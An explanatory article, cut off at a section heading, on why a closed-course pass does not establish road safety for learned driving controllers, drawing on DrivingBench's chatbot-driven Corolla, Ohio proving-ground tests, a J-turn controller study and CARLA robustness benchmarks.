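# Safety assurance for autonomous driving with learned controllers: why passing a closed-course test does not establish road safety

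## Learned driving controllers and how they are tested

A learned driving controller is software that makes driving decisions using a trained model, not only hand-written rules. Robotaxis, driver assistance in private cars and much academic research now rely on such software. A company needs evidence that the software will be safe on public roads before letting it drive there unsupervised. Safety assurance is the work of producing and checking that evidence.

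A closed-course test is a common piece of evidence of safety. The vehicle drives on a track, proving ground or car park that is shut to public traffic, usually while a trained safety driver in the vehicle watches and intervenes when needed. Passing such a test supports a claim about safety on public roads only if several further assumptions hold.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

Most cars on sale that steer themselves are not automated in the technical sense. The usual terms come from the engineering standards body SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The important boundary for safety assurance is between Level 2 and Level 3.

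At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the human is still the driver. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, a carmakers' guide, gives the example of traffic jam assist, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring in slow motorway traffic. The driver has to monitor the road throughout and be ready to take control at any time. UNECE, the UN commission where international vehicle rules are developed, places driver control assistance systems at this level because they perform only part of the driving task.

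At Level 3 and above, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, and SAE calls it an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system may still ask a person to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must handle its own failures, if necessary by reaching a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash.

SAE International's levels describe the role each party is expected to play in driving, though they are easily misread as grades of quality. A driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on is still the driver. Similarly, a Level 4 label means that the design needs no human supervision, but it doesn't measure how often the vehicle crashes. The levels apply to the feature engaged at a given moment, so one car can operate at Level 2 on one stretch of road and Level 0 on the next.

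European law defines what "the whole driving task" includes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, divides the task by time scale. Operational functions, such as steering to stay in lane or braking for a sudden hazard, happen over milliseconds. Tactical functions happen over seconds and include choosing a lane, accepting a gap in traffic and overtaking. Choosing the destination is not part of the task.

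The same regulation ties every ADS to an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its makers designed it to work. An ODD can restrict geography, weather, time of day and type of road. For example, it might cover the mapped streets of one city, below 60 km/h, without snow. Any claim about the safety of an ADS applies only within its ODD, and two systems with the same crash rate may drive in very different conditions.

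### Three kinds of learned controller

The traditional design is a modular pipeline. One module detects road users and lane markings, another predicts where the road users will go, a third plans a path, and a fourth turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers can replace any of these modules with a trained model and leave the others as hand-written code. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) credit this design with giving each module a clear objective and making failures relatively easy to trace. They also describe its weak point, the interfaces between modules. A detection module can score well on detection and still pass on information poorly suited to planning.

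An end-to-end network removes those interfaces, or at least trains across them. In its narrowest form, it turns camera images into steering commands. ALVINN did this before the rise of modern deep learning, and PilotNet, a convolutional network trained on human demonstrations, later controlled a vehicle on real roads. The term has since widened. UniAD, for example, still contains detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but its developers organised all of them around the final plan. Many current networks output a trajectory, a short series of future positions, instead of a steering angle, and a separate controller follows it. Guan and colleagues call a system end-to-end if it is trained for the final driving behaviour, however much internal structure it keeps.

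The third kind is a general vision-language model, which developers train on a wide range of images and text, not specifically for driving. It receives camera frames and issues driving commands, much as it would call any other software tool. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) had four such models drive a real Toyota around a cone course while a human driver kept a foot over the brake.

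Other projects have given language models a smaller or more specialised role in cars. Talk2Drive turns spoken requests into settings for an existing driving system. DriveVLM, a vision-language model further trained on driving, proposes decisions and rough trajectories that a conventional planner refines. LINGO-2 learned from driving data and has driven on public roads. The categories "end-to-end network" and "vision-language model" therefore overlap, and readers cannot tell from the label alone which parts of the driving a trained model controls.

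### Imitation learning and reinforcement learning

In imitation learning, engineers record people driving and train a model to reproduce their actions. Each record pairs an observation, such as a camera frame and the current speed, with the driver's action. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average difference between its output and the recorded action. This simple version, called behaviour cloning, has difficulty at junctions, where the same image can call for a left turn, a right turn or neither. Conditional imitation learning addresses this by adding a route command to the input. Drift is a harder problem. A model that strays slightly from the human's path reaches positions that are rare in the recordings, where its next error may be larger, and the errors can compound until the car leaves the road. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations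 a model was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. ChauffeurNet addresses drift by adding artificially disturbed paths to the training data, which give the model examples of recovery to copy.

In reinforcement learning, the model acts, usually in simulation, and a reward function scores the outcome. Training then makes the actions that led to higher total scores more likely. The engineers' main decision is what to reward. If they reward only progress and avoiding collisions, training does not encourage the model to leave a cyclist more room than it needs to pass without a collision. According to Guan and colleagues, reinforcement learning has been less dominant in end-to-end driving than imitation and seems most useful as an addition to it, especially for interacting with other traffic and recovering from the model's own errors.

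Developers often use the two in sequence. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, adapted a vision-language model for driving by attaching a planning module of about 1.1 billion parameters. The module outputs a trajectory of 50 points covering the next five seconds, each with a forward position, a sideways position and a heading. The team first trained the module to reproduce recorded trajectories. They explain that a recording contains only one of several acceptable futures, so this training may penalise other safe choices, and that the distance between two trajectories does not explicitly capture whether either ends in a collision. They therefore added a reinforcement learning stage that rewarded avoiding collisions, staying on drivable road, making progress and agreeing with human preferences.

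Under either method, nobody writes down what the car should do when a ball rolls out between two parked vans. The car's response depends on a very large number of trained parameters. Engineers can inspect hand-written rules line by line, but they rely much more on tests to find out how a learned controller behaves.

### Simulation, closed course and public road

Tests differ first in whether the controller's actions affect its later inputs. In an open-loop test, engineers replay a recorded drive and compare the controller's proposed trajectory with the one the human driver took. The next frame is the same whatever the controller proposes. In a closed-loop test, the controller's actions change its next input, so after a poor steering command it has to continue from a poor position. Simulations can be open-loop or closed-loop. Tests in which the controller drives a real car, on a track or a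 street, are always closed-loop.

*A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), a report for the US road safety agency NHTSA, divides testing into three settings, which are simulation, closed track and open road. The first global rules for automated driving systems, which a UN forum approved in June 2026, call for manufacturers to use all three, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

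Simulation gives testers the most control. They can set every speed, distance and light level, rerun the same scenario (a traffic situation with adjustable parameters) thousands of times, and simulate crashes without hurting anyone. But the vehicle, its sensors and the other road users are all models, so the result depends on how closely they match the real ones.

Closed-course tests use a real vehicle on a real road surface, with real sensors, brakes and delays between a camera image and a turn of the wheel. Testers choose the layout and the events, and they usually replace other people with dummies and moving platforms. For instance, the track tests in the EU regulation as adopted in 2022 include a pedestrian target that crosses the lane at 5 km/h and a cyclist target that crosses at 15 km/h. Testers can only partly control the weather, and each repetition takes time and staff.

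When testing on public roads, testers choose the route, the time and the safety driver, but they control little else, including how other people behave. The advantage is that the system faces the kind of traffic it will have to handle in use, but a dangerous situation may take a very long time to occur and may be impossible to repeat.

The European Commission divides its minimum approval tests in a similar way. Track tests cover lane keeping, lane changes, collision avoidance, following another vehicle and reacting to one that cuts in. Road tests cover junctions, roundabouts, national traffic rules and roadworks. Simulation can contribute to an approval but cannot be its only basis.

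### What a road safety claim is

A road safety claim states that a system's risk on public roads, within its ODD, is below a given level, such as "This system, in this ODD, causes fewer than one injury crash per million kilometres." The statement "This system drives safely" does not qualify because it specifies neither the conditions nor the level of risk.

The risk can be written as a sum over situations:

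R = Σ f(s) × h(s)

Here s is a type of situation within the ODD, f(s) is how often the vehicle meets it per kilometre, and h(s) is the average harm that results when it does. The claim is that R is below some limit. A situation can add a lot to the sum because it is common or because it causes severe harm, and some of the most harmful situations are very rare.

Regulators usually base the limit on acceptable risk on human driving, but they differ on which drivers to use for comparison. The European Commission calls a risk unreasonable if the combined risk to occupants and other road users is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. According to UN News, the new global rules require performance that matches or exceeds that of a competent human driver. If "manually driven" refers to the average driver, the average includes people who are drunk or exhausted,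 so a competent driver is the stricter standard.

A road safety claim concerns the rate of harm in driving that mostly has not happened yet. People often present three weaker statements about past driving as if they were such claims. The first is that the vehicle *completed the task*, meaning it reached the end of the route, though it may have narrowly missed something on the way. The second is that it *obeyed the rules*, meaning it kept to speed limits, signals and priorities. The European tests treat compliance with traffic rules as one requirement among several, alongside predictable behaviour and reasonable anticipation of what others will do, and a driver who crosses a solid line to get around a crashed lorry may break a rule and lower the risk. The third is that it *had no crash* on a particular set of trips, which is also true of a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone.

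### From a pass to a safe road

Someone who argues from a closed-course pass to a road safety claim needs the following premises, whether or not they state them:

1. **The controller passed.** It met the criteria of the test.
2. **The course represents the road.** The situations on the course resemble those in the ODD closely enough for behaviour in one to be a guide to behaviour in the other.
3. **There were enough trials.** If the controller failed often enough to break the stated limit, the test would probably have revealed it.
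4. **The result is the controller's own.** The success did not depend on a safety driver, or on some other help that will be missing in use.
5. **The deployed system is the one tested.** The model, the rest of the software, the sensors and the vehicle are the same, or any differences do not affect safety.

*Therefore the system is safe on public roads, within its ODD and to the stated level.*

Only the first premise simply describes what happened in the test. In the sum above, representativeness concerns which situations the test included and in what proportions, and the number of trials limits how precisely anyone can estimate the harm in each situation. The other two premises concern whose performance the test measured. Regulators do not assume that the tested and deployed systems are the same. The European Commission requires that any change made to an ADS for testing not affect the results,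 and it provides for an identification number that ties an approval to the relevant software. If any of the premises is false, the system may still be safe, but passing the test is no longer a good reason to think so.

If a human is expected to catch problems the test may have missed, as people often argue, the safety claim is about the system and the person together. It then depends on the person noticing the problem, having time to act and doing the right thing. That person may be a safety driver during a trial, the owner of a car with a Level 2 feature, or someone whom a Level 3 system asks to take over. For a Level 2 feature, the combined claim is the relevant one anyway, since supervision is part of the design. A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to catch problems. If it has a remote operator, that person can ask the vehicle to stop but may not drive it under the European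 regulation.

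## What a closed-course pass measures

DrivingBench, the cone-course test that Ramabadran and colleagues ran in September 2026, produced one pass in eleven attempts. The researchers published the video, vehicle data and commands from every attempt, so readers can check what the pass involved. The test is an extreme example because it used general-purpose models. In *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude But Still Ain't Waymo*, Walford (2026) contrasts these models with the purpose-built systems of Waymo and Tesla, which learned from huge amounts of driving data, and notes that the researchers do not suggest using chatbots to drive people to work.

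### How the test worked

The four models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6, all of the kind sold as chatbots and coding assistants. Each ran on a laptop inside an agent application, a program that lets a model use software tools on its own. A phone hotspot linked the laptop to a small computer on the windscreen of a 2022 Toyota Corolla. That computer ran a modified version of openpilot, an open-source driver assistance program.

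The models had three tools:

- *observe* returned a narrow and a wide camera image, along with the car's speed, its steering position and the time left on the current command.
- *set_motion* took a direction, a steering percentage, a speed of up to 3.5 m/s (12.6 km/h), a duration of 5 to 60 seconds and a short written reason.
- *stop_now* braked immediately.

Openpilot converted the commands into steering torque, acceleration and braking. The model set the direction and speed, and conventional software handled the fine control.

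Each command ran until it expired or a new one replaced it, and the car braked if a command expired. If a model commanded 1 m/s for ten seconds and then took eight seconds to produce its next command, the car could travel about eight metres in the meantime. The researchers chose this design after trying to hide the delay in an earlier version, where the models submitted paths for the car to follow. During one development run, the car moved 2.4 m while the model was planning, and the software then rejected a valid turn because the car had left the start of the path. In the final version, a model had to allow for its own response time.

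A model could also let each command run out and compute the next one while the car was stopped, but this made turning harder because the Corolla's power steering moved the wheel only once the car was rolling. The wheel took a median of 4.0 seconds to complete 90% of a steering change from rest, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was already moving.

The course ran through an empty car park, up one aisle, across and down another, with a left turn, two right turns and a 7 by 5 m finish zone marked with blue cones. Its centreline was 127 m long. The score was the furthest point the car reached along the centreline while within 4 m of it, as a percentage of the total length. This gave the car an 8 m strip, wider than two ordinary traffic lanes. With a 3 m limit, Astra's first attempt would have scored 17% instead of 49%, because the car swung up to 5.4 m from the centreline before recovering.

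The human in the driver's seat braked to end an attempt when the car left the course or was about to hit something. Each model had up to three attempts within one conversation, and after each failure the researchers asked it to reflect on what had gone wrong.

### What the models did

| Model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Median delay before a motion command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | not needed | 4.9 s |
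| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 22.2 s |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 12.5 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.4 s |

Of the four models, only Astra finished the course, on its second attempt. Eight of the eleven attempts failed at the first turn, including all six by Grok and Sol. During development Astra had often declined to drive a real car, but none of the models declined in the reported attempts.

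In the completed run, the car entered the finish zone 4 minutes 44 seconds after Astra's first command, which is the better measure of how long the driving took. Astra gave the stop command at 5:05, and the run officially ended at 5:22, when the human disengaged the system. Over the whole run, the car averaged about 1.5 km/h and stood still for roughly a third of the time. The researchers estimate that a person would need well under a minute.

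Most failures began when a model misread the cones. At the first corner, a diagonal line of cones marked the left edge of the lane, and several models treated it as the right edge. The two failed attempts that got furthest, Astra's first and Fable's third, ended at a later right turn, where the models steered too late or too gently. On its second attempt, Astra commanded speeds of 0.5 to 0.8 m/s, down from 0.7 to 1.5 m/s on its first, and checked the cameras 33 times instead of 13.

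Astra's pass shows that it completed the task, which is a weaker claim than that it drives safely, even on that one course. The pass also depends on allowing retries. Ramabadran and colleagues let readers rank the models on the project's leaderboard by first attempt, and no model finished on its first attempt.

### What the course left out

The car park had kerbs and planted islands but no moving traffic, pedestrians, cyclists, traffic lights or road signs. The models never had to reverse, give way or judge what another person was about to do. The researchers kept the layout the same. They also ran the four trials one after another, so the test could show little about other weather or light.

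The test left out road speeds, which is a serious omission because a faster car travels further during each delay. At walking pace, the Corolla typically travelled about 4 m between the last image Astra received and the start of its next command. At 50 km/h, a car covers 68 m in Astra's median delay of 4.9 seconds. Stopping while Astra computed its next command got the car safely through parts of the course, but stopping in moving traffic is itself dangerous.

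Ramabadran and colleagues list several limits of their study. Only one trial per model was independent, because later attempts drew on the same conversation. Each model also ran in a particular application with its own instructions and delays, so the results compare combinations of model and application. When a model commanded full steering, the car usually steered less than that, with a turning radius of about 16 m. The researchers designed the turns around this limit, but it still made late corrections difficult. The cameras did not cover the ground beside, behind or immediately in front of the car. The instructions were also slightly misleading, since they gave the time for a right-angle turn at 1 m/s as about 60 seconds, while the measured radius implies about 25.

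### What proving grounds do well

Professional proving grounds can test much more than this. They are particularly good for dangerous events, because testers can stage the same event repeatedly and change one detail at a time. In 2020, the robotaxi company Waymo reported that staff at its site on a former air force base in California had built a library of more than 40,000 scenarios, including a person stepping out of a portable toilet into the street and rubbish falling from the lorry in front. Another developer, Nuro (2025), uses its Las Vegas track to stage pedestrians emerging from hidden places at night, unpredictable cyclists and failed traffic lights.

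A state project in Ohio shows what this kind of testing can find. Before driving a Level 3 prototype on rural roads, engineers tested it at a proving ground, using soft dummies and robotic platforms in place of other road users. *Closed Track Testing To Assess Prototype Level-3 Autonomous Vehicle Readiness* (Rampilla, Freistuhler et al., 2024) describes the method, and the *Ohio Rural Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Project Final Evaluation Report* (2024) gives detailed results. The prototype was a pair of Ford Transit vans running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo is a modular pipeline, and the vans' version used a trained model to detect objects in data from lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

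The engineers placed stationary obstacles on and beside the vans' path and measured how far away the system first detected them. It detected cars and adult pedestrians at about 50 m, but child pedestrians and lorry trailers only at about 24 m. The engineers then worked out the highest speed from which a van could stop in time:

v = √(2ad)

Here a is the braking rate and d is the detection distance. Braking at 0.3 g, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop, a van could stop within 24 m from about 43 km/h and within 50 m from about 62 km/h. The engineers had expected to run the system at up to 55 mph (89 km/h). The formula assumes that braking begins at the moment of detection, so the true limits at 0.3 g would be lower.

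Track tests can also reveal how software and vehicle behave together. When the Ohio engineers switched on automated driving at speed shortly before a planned lane change, the van swerved with a sideways acceleration of about 0.4 g, ten times that of its normal lane changes. The DrivingBench researchers found a similar problem when they calibrated the Corolla. When commanded to set off at 0.8 to 1.5 m/s, the car reached 1.6 to 2.4 m/s, because the software kept increasing its acceleration request while the car was stationary. A simulation in which the car always reached and held the requested speed would not have shown this.

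In fault injection, testers disable or corrupt part of a system to see how the rest responds. A proving ground is a sensible place to do this with a real vehicle. The Ohio engineers found that a driver could engage the vans' automated mode with the lidar switched off, which left the system unable to detect objects. They had found nearly the same defect in an earlier prototype running different software, and had added checks that the sensors were working before and during automated driving.

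Developers also use tracks to check their simulators. Waymo restages scenarios that its software has already completed in simulation. If the real car brakes later or turns wider than the simulated one, the engineers know the simulator needs correcting and that they should be careful with its other results.

Finally, track tests can screen out systems that are not ready. Nuro tests new behaviours and updated models on its track before trying them on public roads. Rampilla and colleagues say the main aim of the Ohio tests was to identify a safe ODD for the prototype, and the findings became instructions for its safety drivers on when to take control. Above 35 mph (56 km/h), for instance, the driver had to take control if a stopped or slow obstacle was in the lane. The driver also had to take over when the van tried to change lanes with another vehicle alongside, because on the track it had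 drifted towards a dummy car in its blind spot.

The two vans and a third vehicle then drove 2,611 miles (about 4,200 km) in automated mode on public roads. The project recorded 726 disengagements, events in which the driver or the system ended automated control, though some were only failed attempts to switch the system back on. For the Transit vans, the most common recorded reasons were problems with object detection and with localisation, the system's estimate of its own position. The object-detection problems had already been clear in the track tests. Those tests had also shown that the vans relied on a single positioning system, but how often this would matter became clear only on a public route with hills, ravines and poor mobile coverage. In another part of the project, lorry drivers testing a convoy-driving system noticed that its sensors picked up guardrails and bridge supports on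 public roads, which had not happened on the track.

### Why a failure is stronger evidence than a pass

A road safety claim covers the whole ODD, so one serious, repeatable failure can disprove it. If the ODD includes streets where children cross and cars travel at 60 km/h, a system that doesn't detect a child until the child is 24 m away is not safe there, even if it changes lanes well every time.

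A failure also has a cause that engineers can look for. Once the Ohio engineers knew that the detection range was short, they could predict trouble on any fast road, including roads unlike the track. They relied on this kind of reasoning because, as they acknowledged, track tests could cover only a small share of the situations the vans would meet. A pass is less informative because it shows that the system coped in the tested situation, but often doesn't show why.

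Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difference clearer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a safe controller passes a certain test 99% of the time and an unsafe one passes 80% of the time. Someone who starts out thinking a controller equally likely to be safe or unsafe should update as follows:

P(safe | pass) = 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.80) ≈ 55%

P(safe | fail) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 5%

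A pass hardly changes the estimated probability that the controller is safe, while a failure means it is almost certainly unsafe. These figures are for an easy test, which most unsafe controllers pass. If unsafe controllers passed only 10% of the time, a pass would raise the probability of safety to about 91%. A pass is therefore stronger evidence of safety when the test catches unsafe controllers more reliably. On a course without pedestrians, a controller that cannot detect pedestrians passes as often as one that can, so passing is no evidence of that ability.

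Failed tests also need careful interpretation. If a system is designed only for dry weather, skidding on snow does not refute the claim that it is safe within its design conditions. In DrivingBench, Sol's third attempt ended at 2.8 m/s after the model had commanded 1 m/s, so the car's low-level software probably contributed to the failure. Even so, three of the four models could not complete a simple course at walking pace with this equipment. That result is enough on its own to justify keeping those combinations of model and equipment off public roads.

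### A controller that memorises the course

An engineer could drive the DrivingBench course once, recording the steering angle and speed at every metre, and a controller with no cameras could then replay the recording based on how far the car had travelled. Because the researchers returned the car to the same marked position before each attempt, with its wheels aligned to a fixed line, the replay would have a good chance of staying within 4 m of the centreline all the way to the finish. It would also take about as long as the engineer did, which is much less time than Astra took.

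This controller cannot detect a cone or a child, and it would park in the wrong place if someone moved the finish zone ten metres to the left. On the original course, it would still score 100%, the same as Astra. The score alone therefore does not show whether a controller responds to its surroundings.

Other evidence from DrivingBench does distinguish them. Astra had no previous experience of the course, and its first attempt ended just before halfway, so the rest of the course was new to it on its second attempt. The published commands and camera images also show it adjusting its steering to what it saw. This is good evidence that Astra was using the cameras, but it comes from the record of the run, not from the fact that Astra finished. Testers can get stronger evidence by changing the layout between attempts without showing developers the new one.

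Few developers would submit a recording, but a learned controller can depend on accidental features of a course in less obvious ways. On Sol's second attempt, the model treated green cones as the left side of the lane and red cones as the right. The colours had no such meaning, and the car crossed the cone line. If the researchers had happened to arrange the cones that way, the same rule might have taken the car round the corner and earned Sol a better score, even though it is useless on a road without coloured cones. A controller that trains on a course, or whose developers keep adjusting it until it passes, has many more opportunities to pick up rules like this.

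### The comparison with a driving licence

A driving examiner might watch a candidate for half an hour, see no emergencies, and then license that person to drive almost anywhere for decades. If such a small sample is enough for a human, it can seem unfair to demand much more from a machine.

Some Chinese reports described Astra's run as the first time a large AI model had passed Subject Two, the closed-site part of the Chinese driving test. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 objected in *不用专门训练自动驾驶，GPT-6 Astra已经能开真车了？* (2026) that DrivingBench followed no country's test standard. The comparison with Subject Two also proves less than it appears to, because a Chinese candidate who passes Subject Two still has to pass a test on public roads.

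A driving test measures only a small part of what makes a person fit to drive. The examiner can take the rest for granted because nearly all candidates share it. By seventeen or eighteen, candidates have spent years recognising people in poor light, predicting where they will walk and learning how heavy objects move. Candidates also want to stay alive. An examiner who sees a candidate stop for an adult does not need to check separately that the candidate can see a child at the same distance. Examiners also have the record of millions of earlier drivers who passed similar tests, which shows roughly how people drive after passing.

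Those guarantees do not hold for a learned controller. The Ohio vans could follow a route, keep to their lane and stop at stop signs, but they detected a child at only half the distance at which they detected an adult. Driving examiners do not check for that combination of abilities because it would be very unusual in a human, but testers of learned controllers have to check for it.

General-purpose models have absorbed a great deal of human knowledge and can explain why a ball rolling into the road may mean that a child is following. This narrows the gap, but DrivingBench suggests that such knowledge does not reliably guide a model's driving. After its second attempt, Sol correctly identified its mistake about the cone colours. It began the third by stating that it would ignore the colours, then gave two commands to drive straight ahead and failed at the same corner. An examiner would expect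 a human candidate who explained an error that clearly to at least try steering differently.

Passing a bad driver is also a less serious mistake than passing a faulty controller for a fleet. Some people who pass the driving test turn out to be bad drivers, and many countries place extra restrictions on new drivers because they crash more often. But each bad driver usually drives only one car at a time. A company can install the same learned controller in thousands of cars, and all of them will have any fault the test missed.

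## Whether the course represents the road

Testers will not find a fault if the situation that triggers it never comes up on the course. For a course to represent the road, the same situations must therefore occur on both, at similar frequencies. In statistics, the possible situations and their frequencies form a distribution, and a mismatch between the course's distribution and the road's is called distribution shift.

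In the sum R = Σ f(s) × h(s), the frequencies f(s) can differ between the course and the road. A pedestrian might step out once every 100 m on the course and once every 10 km on the road. Testers can correct for this by measuring the average harm h(s) on the course and multiplying it by the road frequency. But the test gives no estimate of h(s) for a situation that never occurs on the course.

The correction also fails if situations are described too coarsely. For example, "an adult crosses at 5 km/h" covers both dry conditions at noon and wet conditions at dusk, and a controller may handle one but not the other. Testers have to guess which differences affect a learned controller.

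If the distribution of the training data differs from that of road conditions, the controller is likely to drive worse on the road. If the course resembles the training data more than it resembles the road, the test will not reveal this drop in performance.

Differences between course and road have four main sources:

- physical conditions, such as grip, light and the state of the car when a manoeuvre begins
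- unfamiliar objects and events
- other road users, who react to what the car does
- the controller's own errors, which can put the car in positions that its training data does not cover

### Changed physical conditions

In a J-turn, a car reverses at speed, spins 180° and drives off forwards without changing its direction of travel. Engineers study this stunt as a last resort for avoiding a crash when braking is not enough. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested how well a learned controller called G-Maneuver performs the J-turn outside the conditions in which it was developed.

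G-Maneuver produces a schedule of five phases, from reversing to final braking, with rules for switching between them. The most important thresholds are the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer and the change of heading at which it starts to counter-steer. The developers worked in simulation on dry asphalt, always from the same starting state, and reported a success rate of 90.11%.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran the controller in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They varied the weather, the time of day, both thresholds, the wait between placing the car in the scene and starting the manoeuvre, and how long the simulation continued afterwards. Running every combination once took 1,152 trials. A trial counted as complete if the car turned to within 10° of a half-turn while the controller was active. A complete trial counted as accepted if the car had also almost stopped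 rotating and sliding during the last half-second, so that normal driving could resume.

Only 215 trials (18.7%) were complete and 195 (16.9%) were accepted. The car turned too little in 666 trials, including 299 in which it turned less than 30°, and too far in another 271.

| Condition | Setting | Trials accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Weather (friction coefficient) | Clear or cloudy (0.9) | 20.1% |
| | Rain (0.6) | 22.6% |
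| | Fog (0.85) | 4.9% |
| Wait before the manoeuvre | 0.5 s | 0% |
| | 2.5 to 6.5 s | 17.0% to 27.1% |
| Reverse speed at which steering starts | 6 m/s | 43.8% with the earliest counter-steering, otherwise 0% |
| | 10 m/s | 37.5% to 56.2% |
| | 14 m/s | 12.5% with the earliest counter-steering, otherwise 0% |
| | 18 m/s | 2.1% with the earliest counter-steering, otherwise 0% |
| Time of day | Day | 16.8% |
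| | Night | 17.0% |

The fall from 90% to 17% does not measure how often the controller would fail on the road. The thresholds are part of the controller, and a developer would set them before using it. Six of the twelve threshold combinations, which account for half of all trials, never produced an accepted trial. With the best combination, 54 of 96 trials were accepted. A quarter of those 96 started half a second after the simulator placed the car in the scene, probably while it was still settling on its suspension, and all of them failed. Without them, 54 of 72 trials were accepted, or 75%. That is still worse than 90%, but much closer to it than 17% is.

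The weather results are also hard to interpret. The fog trials went badly, but fog may not be the reason, because the car was already rolling at 0.49 m/s when the manoeuvre began. Rain gave the least grip but slightly better results than dry weather, which is odd for a manoeuvre that works the tyres to their limit.

The study is more convincing on the choice of pass mark. The researchers' simulation test software also had a looser built-in score, which measured heading over the whole run and allowed a 25° error. The best setting by that score was to start steering at 18 m/s and counter-steer late, with 54.2% success. No trial with that setting was complete by the stricter test. The car typically stopped turning at 158° and coasted the rest of the way after the controller handed back control. A developer who relied on the looser score would have chosen one of the worst settings.

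The researchers then performed two J-turns with a real Mini Cooper in an open car park, at a low speed where the simulation predicted success. The car turned through 179.3° and 170.7°, close to the simulated average of 181.6° for accepted trials. The peak angle between where the car pointed and where it was going was also close, at 87.6° on the real car and about 85° in simulation. But average peak sideways acceleration in accepted simulated trials was between 3.5 and 11 times the real figure, while the simulated body rolled only about a tenth as much. In runs under development conditions, the simulated car reached about 4.9 g, which no tyre can produce on asphalt.

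The real trials therefore support the simulator's predictions of the car's path under one set of gentle driving conditions. They do not confirm any of the failures, because the researchers sensibly did not try those conditions on a real car. The impossible forces also cast doubt on the simulator's predictions for wet roads, where grip matters most.

### Unfamiliar objects and events

A test can easily leave out ordinary hazards such as roadworks and people crossing away from a marked crossing. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) added 100 routes with such hazards to Bench2Drive, a widely used set of driving tests in the CARLA simulator. Seventy-five of the routes have work zones, 10 have pedestrians crossing unexpectedly, and 15 have people hidden by vehicles or buildings. The researchers tested two published end-to-end models without retraining them. LEAD uses cameras, lidar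 and radar, while SimLingo is a vision-language model that uses only cameras.

| | LEAD | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score on Bench2Drive | 94.70 | 85.07 |
| Driving score on Safe2Drive | 39.95 | 41.00 |
| Routes completed successfully on Bench2Drive | 82.10% | 67.27% |
| Routes completed successfully on Safe2Drive | 37% | 48% |
| Safe2Drive routes with a collision | 43% | 45% |

The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how much of the route the car completes with penalties for collisions and broken rules. LEAD was well ahead on the original tests, but SimLingo scored slightly higher on the added hazards, so a ranking from one set of situations may not hold for another. The simulated towns were among those used in training, so unfamiliar surroundings do not explain the drop in scores.

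In one scenario, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. LEAD alternated between braking and accelerating, and hit the child at 20.7 km/h, 1.2 seconds after the child became visible. SimLingo hit the child at 35.9 km/h after 0.65 seconds. Many human drivers would not have started braking in 0.65 seconds either, so SimLingo's more basic mistake was to approach so fast in such poor visibility. Both systems also failed in good weather. All three of the routes on which LEAD ran a red light were in clear daylight, as were four of SimLingo's six.

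These scores mix two effects. The added routes may be unfamiliar to the models, but they may also be harder, and a good human driver might score lower on them too. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) separated the two effects with 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic and differ in only one feature, such as the type of obstacle. Across seven learned models, the success rate on the changed routes fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the familiar versions. A hand-written program with access to the simulator's internal data, which the researchers had extended to handle the new scenarios, succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them were possible to drive.

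The models coped fairly well when they only had to slow down for something unfamiliar, and they mostly ignored harmless distractions, such as a crowd standing on the pavement. They did much worse when the right response was unusual. When lorries or hay bales blocked the whole road, several models drove into them instead of stopping to wait. PlanT 2.0 did worst of the four models that the researchers examined closely, and better sensors would not have helped it because the simulator already gives it the exact position of every object.

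Two of the models were more likely to respond correctly to a deer or a zebra, whose legs look somewhat like a person's, than to a pig or a crocodile. A test engineer who had checked only deer might have concluded that the models could recognise animals in general.

CARLA's images are only partly realistic, so Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their figures apply to real roads. They argue that a model failing in this way in simulation has not yet met a basic requirement for real-world driving.

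### Road users who react

A dummy on a moving platform crosses the track at its set speed whatever the car does, while a person, responding partly to how the car behaves, may stop halfway, step back, or wave the car through and then change their mind. If a car brakes whenever someone approaches the kerb, people may learn that they can walk out in front of it, and other drivers may learn that they can cut in.

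The frequency f(s) therefore depends on the controller as well as the road. A cautious controller and an assertive one can encounter different situations on the same street at the same hour, so observing traffic around human drivers is not enough to predict what a new controller will face.

Some *Fail2Drive* scenarios test parts of this problem. In one, a small group of pedestrians walks along the lane ahead of the car and sometimes pauses. SimLingo collided with them in 87% of cases, often after generating text about a car or cyclist that was not there. In another, a vehicle takes the right of way from the test car. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 crashed noticeably more often when that vehicle was an ordinary car instead of the usual emergency vehicle. Both seem to have learned that only emergency vehicles ignore priority rules.

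Scripted pedestrians do not negotiate with the car, and professional drivers on a proving ground know that they are taking part in a test. A closed course can show whether a car stops for a person who behaves in a particular way, but it gives little information about how people will respond to the car.

### Errors that lead to more errors

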